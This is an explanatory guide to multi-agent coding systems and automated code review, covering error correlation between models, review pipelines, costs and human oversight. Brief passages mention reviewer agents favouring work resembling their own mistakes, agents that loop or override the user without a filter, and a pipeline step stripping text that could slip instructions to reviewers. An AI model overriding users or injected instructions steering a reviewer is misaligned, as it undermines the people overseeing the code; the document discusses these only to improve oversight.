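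On paper, voting can get there. Suppose that each run is wrong 5% of the time, that runs fail independently, and that there are only two possible answers. With five runs, the vote goes wrong if at least three are wrong, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.12%

Thirteen runs bring the error down to about one in a million, comfortably within the standard.

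But suppose that in 1% of cases the brief is misleading and every run makes the same mistake. A single run is still wrong 5% of the time, and the other errors are still independent.

| Runs | Vote is wrong, all errors independent | Vote is wrong, 1% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

No number of votes gets the error rate below 1%, which is 10,000 defects per million and nearly 3,000 times the standard. Beyond three runs, the developer pays for more votes that barely reduce the error. The claim of very high reliability therefore depends on how much of the error the runs share. Repeated runs of one model on one brief have a lot in common, and even different models share some mistakes.

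To estimate how many errors the runs share, a developer can run the same subtasks many times on cases with known answers. Voting will help if the failures are scattered over different cases, but not if the same few cases fail every time.

Voting also requires agents that are right more often than not. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues analyzed, the initial majority was wrong 61% of the time. These were small models on hard questions, and one medical dataset raised that figure, but the same could happen to a strong model on a task near the limit of its ability.

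Finally, somebody has to decide which answers count as the same, which is easy for a number or a yes-or-no question. Five versions of agent B's login function would probably all look different, so the harness would have to run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If all five let the husband's orders through because their brief said that addresses were unique, the outputs would match and the comparison would miss the error.

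### Where to put the checks

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) connects MAST's three groups with three places to put a check: the instructions given to each agent, the handovers between agents, and the criteria for accepting the finished work. For a software team, these are the brief, each handover and the merge.

A mistake in the brief reaches every agent that receives it, so the orchestrator's output needs the most careful checking. It helps to separate what the owner asked for from what an agent believes, and to note where each belief came from. For example, "Every customer has a different email address" would be marked "from reading the code". A short query that counts addresses appearing more than once would show whether this is true before A, B and C began. The orchestrator should also compare its briefs with the original request, since each summary can lose a condition.

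An ordinary program can do much of the checking when one agent hands work to another. *Maat* proposes fixed rules that test whether a message contains all the required fields, whether agents refer to the same things consistently, and whether the output still meets the original requirements. Such rules would catch agent A writing "email" where C expects "username". They use few tokens, and persuasive wording can't get a bad answer past them. But they wouldn't detect a false belief that all the agents share. The paper describes its match with MAST as conceptual and doesn't claim to have solved the failures.

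Unverified claims should stay labeled as unverified when they pass from one agent to the next. The blocking experiment suggests that a failed check must also stop the handover, because a warning alone did nothing. If agents disagree, the harness should pass on the minority's answer and its evidence along with the majority's. Otherwise the next agent has no record of the dispute.

Before the merge, the harness runs the tests on the combined code, and the reviewer should get the owner's original request as well as the briefs. In step 6 of the login run, the reviewer had only the briefs, so it could confirm that C had followed its instructions but not that the instructions were sensible. Realistic customer data, including a couple who share an address, would have given it a chance to see the fault.

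A second check can help a lot if it misses different errors from the first. If two checks each catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. For the eight-part job, the chance that at least one error remains falls from 8% with one check to 1.6% with two. If both checks miss the same errors, it stays at 8%. A developer therefore gains more from combining a database query, a fixed rule and a test of the finished page than from asking the same model to read the same brief three times.

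## Choosing which models do the work and which review it

The login page's developer can ask the agent that wrote the code to review it in the same session, ask the same model to review it in a new session with a clean context, or ask another provider's model to review it.

| Reviewer | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Author agent, same session | One more request, but the model has to process the whole session again | Faults in choices it has already justified, and details buried in a long context |
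| Same model, clean context | A new session, in which the reviewer has to look up any other code it needs | Faults the model tends to overlook in anyone's code, and anything that only the earlier conversation explains |
| Another provider's model, clean context | The same, plus a second account and a second company that receives the code | Faults that both models overlook |

### What a clean context adds

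Cognition uses the second arrangement. Yan reports that its reviewer, Devin Review, finds an average of two bugs in each pull request Devin writes, and that about 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. The two agents often go through several cycles, finding new bugs each time, before a person opens the pull request.

These are Cognition's own figures, and it has published no control. Yan says the loop worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand, but he doesn't say how many bugs Devin would have found by rereading its code in the same session. So it's unclear from the figures how much of the benefit comes from the clean context.

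Yan gives two reasons why it should help. One is that a reviewer without the instructions may question something the author did only because it was told to. If the shop's owner had asked for separate messages for a wrong address and a wrong password, the author agent would have written them, but a reviewer that hadn't seen the request might object.

The other reason is *context rot*, the tendency of models to make worse decisions as their context grows. A model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the tokens in its context by how relevant they seem to the next step. In each unit of this mechanism, the weights add up to one. If one token matters and scores *s* points higher than each of *n* others, its weight is

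e<sup>*s*</sup> / (e<sup>*s*</sup> + *n*)

With *s* = 5, the token that matters gets 2.9% of the weight among 5,000 others and 0.3% among 50,000. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) gives roughly these lengths for a typical review session and a typical working session, respectively. Real models have many such units and can learn to score important tokens much higher, so the example exaggerates the effect. But Hong and colleagues (2025), whom Song cites, found that performance fell with longer inputs in all 18 models they tested.

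Song also ran a controlled test in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), planted five errors in each, and then reviewed them. A clean-context review had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review in that session. The clean-context review's advantage was statistically reliable only over the second review.

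The second conclusion is fragile. Song left out one of the three self-review runs because its records could not be verified, and with that run included, the clean context would have done significantly better. The pieces were also short, so the original sessions were probably shorter than Devin's are after hours of work, when context rot should matter most.

It is unclear whether a clean-context reviewer should get the original request. In Song's test, reviewers that had it scored 23.8%, lower than those without it, though the difference could be due to chance. But a reviewer without the request can't tell whether the code does what the owner wanted. One solution is to have the reviewer list faults from the code alone first, then compare the code with the request. Cognition instead relies on Devin, which has the whole conversation in context, to decide which of the reviewer's findings to act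 on. Yan considers this filter essential because without it the agents can loop, do work nobody wanted or override the user.

### What the reviewer is asked to look for

The wording of the review request may matter as much as the context. *The Bug That Shipped*, a blog post by Vagabond Research, describes 3,000 trials in which five leading models wrote code with common production faults and then reviewed it in the same session. The models caught the fault 13% of the time when asked openly for any concerns, and every time when asked about the situation in which the code would fail.

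In one trial, the models wrote a program that runs scheduled tasks, such as emailing customers a daily summary. If a company runs two copies of the program, every customer gets two emails. Four of the five models never mentioned this problem in an open review, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time. All of them explained it when the blogger asked what would happen with two copies. In another trial, the review praised the code for reading a table piece by piece when it actually loaded the whole table into memory.

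Nobody has replicated the test, and a pointed question gives away much of the answer, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of how reviewers would do on faults that nobody has thought of. Still, the result suggests that reviews could easily be improved by giving the reviewer a list of situations to consider. For the login page, these could include two customers who share an email address and a stranger who tries a thousand addresses in a row. Danjou, in *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, describes something similar, with several review agents that each look for a different kind of fault. They all run on one base model and share its blind spots, so he also relies on fixed checks and his own final review.

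### How two reviewers' misses combine

A second reviewer is useful only for the bugs that the first one missed. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *q* of the bugs, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same bugs. The share that both miss is

*q*<sup>2</sup> + *ρ* × *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the share that both would miss by chance. The second adds the overlap that comes from making similar mistakes.

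If each reviewer misses 30% of the bugs and their errors are independent, both miss 9%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. Out of 100 bugs, the first reviewer misses 30. The second finds 21 of these in the independent case and only 10 or 11 in the correlated case, for the same price.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

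These percentages can't go into the formula because they count only the questions that both models got wrong. Two studies measured the correlation itself. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested models on exam-style questions and programming problems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The last column applies the formula to two reviewers that each miss 30% of bugs.

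| Models compared | Task | Correlation | Bugs both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models (Chen) | Programming problems | 0.27 | 14.7% |
| Different models of similar quality (Chen) | Exam-style questions | 0.42 | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Judging answers | 0.56 | 20.8% |
| One model asked repeatedly (Chen) | Exam-style questions | 0.80 | 25.8% |

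None of these tasks is code review, so the last column is only a rough guide, but it suggests that adding a second model helps more than running the same model twice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern when small models estimated quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from different models.

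Changing the provider seems to make little difference to how alike two models are. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. In Chen's data, models from the same family were only slightly more alike than models from different families. A developer who can't send code to a second company might therefore get much of the benefit by using another model from the same provider.

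### Whether stronger models err more alike

Most of the evidence suggests that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern, which agrees with the leaderboard results. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small models that anyone can download were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20.

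Some of that difference could come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 4% of the key is wrong, and all the strong models answer those items correctly and so are marked wrong. If each model also makes independent mistakes that bring its apparent error rate to 8%, the correlation between their apparent errors would be 0.48, even though their real mistakes were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues showed that random mistakes in the key barely changed the correlation among their weaker judges, but such mistakes would matter much more for judges that are nearly always right. The researchers also adjusted for question difficulty, which hardly changed the result in the main comparison.

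Errors of strong and small models had a correlation of only 0.07, so it is tempting to add a cheap, very different reviewer. But such a reviewer also misses more. When two reviewers miss different shares *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>, the formula becomes

*q*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* × √(*q*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) × *q*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>2</sub>))

If the strong reviewer misses 30% of bugs, the weak one misses 60%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.07, both will miss 19.6% of bugs. Two strong reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 would both miss almost the same share. The weak reviewer may still be the better buy if it is much cheaper and doesn't raise too many false alarms.

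### Reviewers that favor familiar work

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models rate their own output higher than comparable text from other sources. Using a different model as the judge doesn't entirely solve this problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version with known answers and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

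A model can show this *self-preference* without recognizing its own writing. Kim, Garg and colleagues point out that a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself. For example, a reviewer that assumes every customer has a different email address will accept code that relies on this, whoever wrote it. Both studies used short answers and older models, so they don't show how leniently current models review code.

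### The same mistakes in software

Long before language models, software engineers tried to make errors independent by having different people write the same program. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a version, and a vote decides between their outputs. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 people separately write a missile-launch program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

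In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents and ran 48 of the agents' programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard. A reviewer from another provider may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, so clarifying the brief can help more than changing the model.

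Even so, the variety helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three that voted failed on 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When one model wrote all the versions, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

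### Testing a second provider's reviewer

The most direct test is *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up that gave the same 30 pieces to reviewers from other providers. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of about 32%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 27% to 29%, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 24% to 27%. None of these scores differed significantly from the 28.6% that Claude scored with a clean context, so a single review from another provider was not clearly better.

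Combining reviews made more difference. One clean-context review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two clean-context reviews by Claude found 64. Song also tried other combinations of the recorded runs. The mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and the Claude pairs found 30% to 43%.

In the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. Both actually missed 65, for which the formula gives a correlation of about 0.31, close to Chen's figure for programming problems.

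But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of the 145 errors that could be compared, while the mixed pair found 82. That difference could be due to chance, so the gain over two Claude reviews may come partly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The scoring was also rough. A program matched the findings to a Korean answer key, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the run behind the main comparison were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score.

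The best choice of reviewer may also depend on the kind of work. On code, Claude's clean-context reviews scored higher than any outside reviewer's, while on tutorials every outside reviewer beat every form of review by Claude. Song didn't test these differences for significance. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge, and in most of those the reviewer claimed that some feature or tool did not exist.

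In April 2026, GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, an agent that uses GPT-5.4 to review the work of a Claude coding agent. In May it added the reverse, with Claude reviewing the work of GPT models (GitHub, 2026). The coding agent can ask for a review after it drafts a plan, after a complex change, and after it writes tests but before it runs them. GitHub expects the biggest gains from reviewing the plan.

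In GitHub's own test, adding Rubber Duck to Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed about three-quarters of the gap to the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of difficult coding tasks. GitHub published no comparison with a second Claude model as the reviewer, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from using another provider's model and how much from having any review at all.

### Sending each subtask to the best model

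Different models can also share the work itself. Yan says Cognition has run Claude and GPT together in production, with "real gains in the trickiest scenarios," but gives no figures. Some models are better at debugging, others at interpreting images or writing tests, so the system sends each subtask to the model that does it best. On the login page, one model might write the tests while another checks a screenshot of the form.

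Chen's results are less encouraging. On a mixed set of exam-style questions, the best single model was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect choice among 15 models for each question would have raised that to 96.7%. The best of four automatic routers achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which could be due to chance. One router, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model.

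The two findings can both be right. It may be hard to tell from the text of an exam question which model will answer it correctly, but a subtask with a screenshot clearly needs a model that is good with images. A developer can test whether routing is worthwhile by running each model on a sample of every kind of subtask. If one model does best on every kind, routing is unnecessary.

### When a weaker model has to ask for help

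Larger savings would come from letting a cheap model do most of the work and consult an expensive one only when it gets stuck. Cognition tried this arrangement, which it calls the "smart friend," in its code editor, Windsurf. Its own small, fast model, SWE-1.5, did the work and could consult Claude Sonnet 4.5. The combination was fast and cheap, but it closed only a small part of the quality gap between the two models.

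The difficulty was that the weaker model, SWE-1.5, had to decide when to ask Sonnet for help and what to ask. When an orchestrator delegates to a smaller model, the stronger model judges which parts are hard. Here, SWE-1.5 had to notice that a task was beyond it, and a model that misunderstands a problem may find it easy. If SWE-1.5 had never opened an important file, it wouldn't mention the file in its question, and Sonnet would often guess at the contents.

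Cognition found several partial remedies. The weaker model can call the stronger one at least once on every task, or whenever a particular kind of problem comes up, such as a merge conflict. Sending its whole context with an open question, such as "what should I do?", works better than sending a few selected facts with a narrow one. The stronger model's reply should specify which file the weaker model should read before calling again, and point out problems that the question didn't cover. Yan reports that the arrangement starts to be worthwhile with the newer SWE-1.6, but he thinks models will need training for it.

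Chen's experiments show how much accuracy depends on choosing the right questions to pass to a second model. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the system passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 if the answers disagreed too much. This was about 12 percentage points more accurate than choosing questions at random for Opus on the same budget. When Chen added noise to the measure of disagreement until it was barely better than chance, the advantage fell to about one point.

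A coding agent rarely has such a convenient signal, because five half-finished programs are harder to compare than five answers to a question. Until weaker models get better at detecting when a task is beyond them, the developer can set rules for when they must consult a stronger model. On the login page, the harness could require the cheap model to do this before changing anything that handles passwords, even if the change looks easy.

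## Running automated code review and paying for it

A developer can start a single review by hand, but a company with thousands of changes a month needs a *review pipeline*, a fixed series of steps that runs on every change. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes its early attempt to work without one in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). Its engineers gave a language model the changed lines and asked it to find bugs. They got vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

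### From tests to verdict

The harness should run the cheapest checks first, which are the tests and the *static checks*, programs that inspect code without running it. If the code compiles, any syntax error that a model reports is wrong. If it doesn't compile, the author can fix it before anyone pays for a review. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its review product, suggests telling reviewers not to report anything these checks already enforce. According to *Claude Code Review*, a guide from Qodex, which sells automated testing, the product doesn't run a project's tests, so a team has to require them separately.

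Next, the harness gathers what the reviewers need to read. Cloudflare removes most machine-generated files but keeps changes to a database's structure, even though tools often label them as generated. It puts the description of the change and earlier comments in one shared file, because copying them to seven reviewers would use seven times as many tokens. Reviewers can also search the rest of the code, since they otherwise couldn't tell whether another function already handles an error. The harness also removes any text in the description that imitates its formatting tags, since an author could use such text to slip instructions to the reviewers.

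The harness then starts the specialist reviewers. Cloudflare has seven, covering code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and the file of instructions that coding agents read. Each has a list of faults to report and a list of faults to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, ignores risks that require unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers the list of faults to ignore more valuable because developers who get many theoretical warnings quickly learn to skip them. A single reviewer given a general request may also miss faults that it would find if asked about them directly, as happened in Vagabond Research's trials.

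Another agent now tries to disprove each finding. Anthropic's product checks findings against how the code behaves. Anthropic says that in ultrareview, the deeper cloud version, agents independently reproduce every finding before reporting it. On the login page, an agent could enter a registered address and an unregistered one and compare the messages. If they are identical, the wording doesn't reveal who has an account, and the finding is wrong.

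Suppose the specialists report ten faults, of which four are real. If this step rejects five of the six false ones and one of the real ones, the author gets four findings, three of them real. Precision rises from 40% to 75%, but the author doesn't hear about one real fault. Without the step, the author would read ten findings, most of them wrong, and might read the next review less carefully.

Two specialists often report the same fault, so an orchestrator, which Cloudflare calls the coordinator, merges their findings. Duplicates waste the author's time and can distort the verdict. At Cloudflare, several warnings together can prevent a change from being approved, so if three reviewers reported the same slow database query, that single problem could be mistaken for a pattern of problems.

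The coordinator then ranks the remaining findings, so that the message that reveals who has an account isn't listed alongside a complaint about a variable's name. Cloudflare labels a finding "critical" if the problem would cause an outage or let an attacker in, and a "suggestion" if it is an optional improvement. Anthropic has a separate label for bugs that predate the change, so that the author of a small fix doesn't have to repair them first.

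Finally, the pipeline either reports its findings or blocks the merge. Reporting only helps if somebody reads the report, and blocking requires an override for emergencies and for cases where the pipeline is wrong.

### Two systems in use

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced the product in March 2026. Cloudflare's figures cover 10 March to 9 April 2026. Both companies report on their own systems.

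| | Cloudflare | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Cloudflare's own engineers | Anthropic's engineers and paying customers |
| Agents per review | 2 for a tiny change, 7 or more for a large one | More for larger changes |
| Time | Median of 3 minutes 39 seconds | Average of about 20 minutes |
| Cost per review | Average of $1.19 | Average of $15–25 |
| Findings | 1.2 per review | 7.5 on changes over 1,000 lines, 0.5 on those under 50 |
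| Effect on the merge | Can approve or block | Neither approves nor blocks |

Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (another name for pull requests), an average of 2.7 each. At $1.19 a review, it cost about $3.25 per merge request and $156,000 for the month. This excludes the cost of the engineers who built and maintain the system, and it counts one of the models as free because Cloudflare runs it on its own service. Most of the price gap probably comes from differences in how much work the agents do, but neither company has tested both systems on the same changes, so the benefit of paying more is unknown.

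Cloudflare's system approves a change with one or two ordinary warnings and blocks it for any critical finding. A human reviewer can force approval by commenting "break glass", which happened on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because most merge requests were probably never blocked and so needed no override. If the system blocked 5% of them, or about 2,400, the overrides would be 12% of the blocks. A developer can also reply "won't fix" to a finding, which the system then treats as resolved without an override.

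The post also contains at least one mistake. It reports that the security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but by its own counts the code quality reviewer's proportion was nearly 9%.

Anthropic reports that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16%, and that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The first figure presumably counts the product's own comments, and it doesn't show how many bugs the comments prevented. The second leaves out wrong findings that engineers ignored without marking. Independent tests of recall and precision, which the next section covers, are a better guide to what automated reviewers catch.

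### A monthly budget

In October 2026, the documentation for Anthropic's product still gave an average cost of $15 to $25 per review. Qodex reports that the average was gone by 11 November, and that Anthropic now offers three levels, Quick, Standard and Deep, with no flat price. A team therefore has to run a few reviews and look up its own average, which Anthropic shows for each project. The budget below uses $20 for a deep review and $1.50 for a light one. The lower figure is close to what GitHub and Cursor estimate for their own reviewers, according to Qodex.

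The monthly cost is

pull requests × reviews per pull request × price per review

and the second number is easy to overlook. Each time an author uploads a new version of a change, which developers call a *push*, the system can run another review. For a team with 500 pull requests a month and three pushes on each, the options look like this:

| Plan | Reviews per month | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One deep review of every pull request | 500 deep | $10,000 |
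| A deep review after every push | 1,500 deep | $30,000 |
| A light review after every push | 1,500 light | $2,250 |
| The same, plus one deep review of the 50 riskiest pull requests | 1,500 light, 50 deep | $3,250 |

If an engineer costs $100 an hour, including overheads, a $20 review costs as much as 12 minutes of their time, and the $10,000 for 500 pull requests would pay for 100 hours. If people spend half an hour on each of those pull requests, their reviews cost $25,000. Automated review also takes up engineers' time, because somebody has to read its findings. A large change at Anthropic gets 7.5 findings on average. At five minutes each, reading them takes about 37 minutes and costs about $62, roughly three times the price of the review.

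A review can still save money if it prevents expensive bugs. Suppose a bug that reaches customers takes four hours to find and fix, at a cost of $400. Ignoring the time spent reading reviews, one deep review per pull request pays for itself if it prevents one such bug in every 20 pull requests. With a deep review after each of three pushes, the reviews have to prevent one in about every seven pull requests. The second and third reviews mostly cover code that an agent has already reviewed, so they may not find many more bugs.

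*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools. In April 2026, each developer opened an average of 44.3 pull requests and spent an average of $856 on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. Adding a $20 review to every pull request would roughly double what such a company spends on AI coding tools.

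### Keeping deep review for risky changes

Cloudflare sorts code changes into three levels of review by their size and the files they touch. Changes of up to ten lines get one general reviewer and a cheaper coordinator. Changes of up to 100 lines get a few specialists. Larger changes get all the relevant specialists, as do changes that touch more than 50 files or a file whose name suggests it is related to security. The three levels cost an average of $0.20, $0.67 and $1.68 per review. The third level made up 60% of reviews and, calculated from these averages, about 85% of the cost.

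Size alone is a poor measure of a change's risk. Anthropic describes a one-line change to one of its services that looked routine but would have broken the login system. Its Code Review flagged the change as critical, and the engineer said they would have missed it. Cloudflare's rule about file names should send many such changes to a full review, but it depends on the names. In the login example, agent B's rules are in a file with the ordinary name "rules", so a later eight-line change that stopped the account from locking might get only the lightest review. The shop's developer should list the sensitive files by name.

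In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) suggests three questions for deciding how much review a change needs: what happens if it breaks, how long the code will be used, and how many people have to understand it. A prototype that one person will discard next week may need only tests. The shop's login page will be used for years and protects customers' data, so it deserves a deep review even though it is small.

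A team can also wait until a pull request is nearly ready before paying for the deep review. By then, the light reviews will have removed many of the simple faults, and the deep review will cover code close to what customers will use. In Anthropic's product, a team can do this by choosing manual reviews, which start only when somebody asks for one.

### When to stop

After an author fixes the defects found in the first review, the next review often reports more. Some are real defects that the first review missed, some come from the fixes, and some are trivial or wrong. Suppose a change has four real defects, each review finds half of those that remain and raises one false alarm, and one fix in ten creates a new defect.

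| Round | Real defects found (average) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 25% |

By the fourth round, three out of four findings are wrong, and an agent that acts on all of them will mostly be changing code that worked. Real reviewers may do even worse in later rounds, because a model tends to miss the same faults each time. The fact that a review still finds something is therefore not a good reason to run another. A few rules can end the loop sooner:

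1. After the first review, report only serious faults. Anthropic recommends this to stop a one-line fix from going through seven rounds over style.

2. Give the reviewer its earlier findings and the author's replies. Cloudflare's coordinator gets both. It drops findings the author has fixed, repeats those that are still open, and normally leaves alone any that a person has closed. A reviewer without this record may keep raising a point that the author has already rejected.

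3. Stop when a completed review confirms no serious fault.

4. Set a maximum, such as three rounds, and then hand the change to a person. If reviews are still confirming serious faults at that point, the change is probably too large or its brief unclear. Splitting the change or rewriting the brief will help more than a fourth round.

The word "completed" in the third rule matters because a merge can still go ahead when a review by Anthropic's product fails, runs out of time or hits the monthly spending cap. A harness that checks only for serious findings could treat a review that never ran as a clean one.

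Individual reviews need limits too. Cloudflare gives most specialist agents five minutes and the whole group 25, so one stuck agent can't delay everyone. Its developers used to cancel reviews that looked frozen while the model was still working. The company nearly eliminated these cancellations by printing a message every 30 seconds to show that the model was thinking.

### More code than people can read

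Agents have made code much faster to write, but people still read at the same speed. In a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Kerner (2026) reported the results in November in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…*. The survey reached 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated code review and so had an interest in the results.

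In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. This could mean that an agent rereads its work in the same session or in a new one with a clean context, which affects what the review is likely to catch. Developers also still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, according to 82% of respondents. But 58% said they understand the purpose of such code without understanding every detail, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

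He and colleagues examined records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. Such records of what developers did are better evidence than opinions. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It roughly reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

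| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Combined with the growth in volume, the shares imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

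The quality measures barely moved. *Reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change, stayed flat as a share of all changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. They can't rule out a slower decline because they had no records of outages or of how hard the code had become to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, and many of its projects were new.

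Figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, look much worse. Osmani reports that as Faros's customers moved from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request rose by 243% and merges without review rose by 31%. Osmani also warns that Faros has a commercial interest in such results. Both findings could be true, since Faros counted incidents while He and colleagues counted reverts and follow-up fixes, and a team can repair an outage without reverting the change that caused it.

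### What people still decide

Cloudflare does not consider its system a replacement for human review. Its agents struggle to judge whether a change takes the software's design in the right direction, will break other systems, or contains faults that appear only with unlucky timing. Suppose agent C changes the format of the login page's reply, and the shop's phone app is in a separate project. A reviewing agent can see the change but can't tell that the app still uses the old format, whereas the person who maintains the app can.

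Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payments, permissions, database structure, and interfaces shared with other programs should always go to an engineer who owns that part of the system. Mistakes there are expensive and may be hard to undo, especially if they destroy data. A person should also decide whether to accept a known risk. The shop's owner might leave a minor fault in the login page until after the holiday sales, but the automated reviewer has no information about what a delay would cost.

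Someone must also be accountable for the result. In the survey, 48% of respondents said the person who requested a change is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Fourteen percent named the person who approved the change. Because opinions are so divided, a team should agree on who is accountable before anything goes wrong.

Companies differ on whether a person must approve every change. Anthropic leaves approval to people, but Gill says most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes go out without human review. The company records the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the freedom to skip it until their record improves. Gill and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, then tracking which code people no longer read.

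Letting low-risk pull requests merge without human review can make the remaining reviews better. A reviewer with ten hours a week and 60 pull requests has ten minutes for each, barely enough to skim a large change. If 40 of them are low-risk and can merge after the tests and an automated review, the reviewer has half an hour for each of the other 20.

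## Measuring what automated code review catches

A company that lets some changes merge without human review needs to know how many bugs its automated reviewer misses. This was easy to work out for the login page, because the example stated that the change had four defects and the reviewer found three. Nobody has a complete list of the defects in a real change, because it may contain bugs that no reviewer or customer has noticed.

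### Why nobody can count the missed bugs

Researchers have to use a substitute for a full list of the bugs in the code, and many use the comments that human reviewers left on old pull requests. These are easy to collect, but they include questions, compliments and matters of taste, and they leave out whatever the reviewers overlooked. An agent that reports a real bug the reviewers missed gets no credit for it, and the scoring may count it as a false alarm.

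Bugs that developers later fixed are a firmer standard because somebody confirmed each one, but a list of them omits every bug that nobody has fixed yet. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that were already in the code and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents then searched the old versions for bugs, which is harder than reviewing one change because the bug could be anywhere in the project. The best run found 20.8% of the listed bugs. In every run, at least 91% of the findings matched nothing on the list, and these could be false alarms or real bugs that nobody had fixed.

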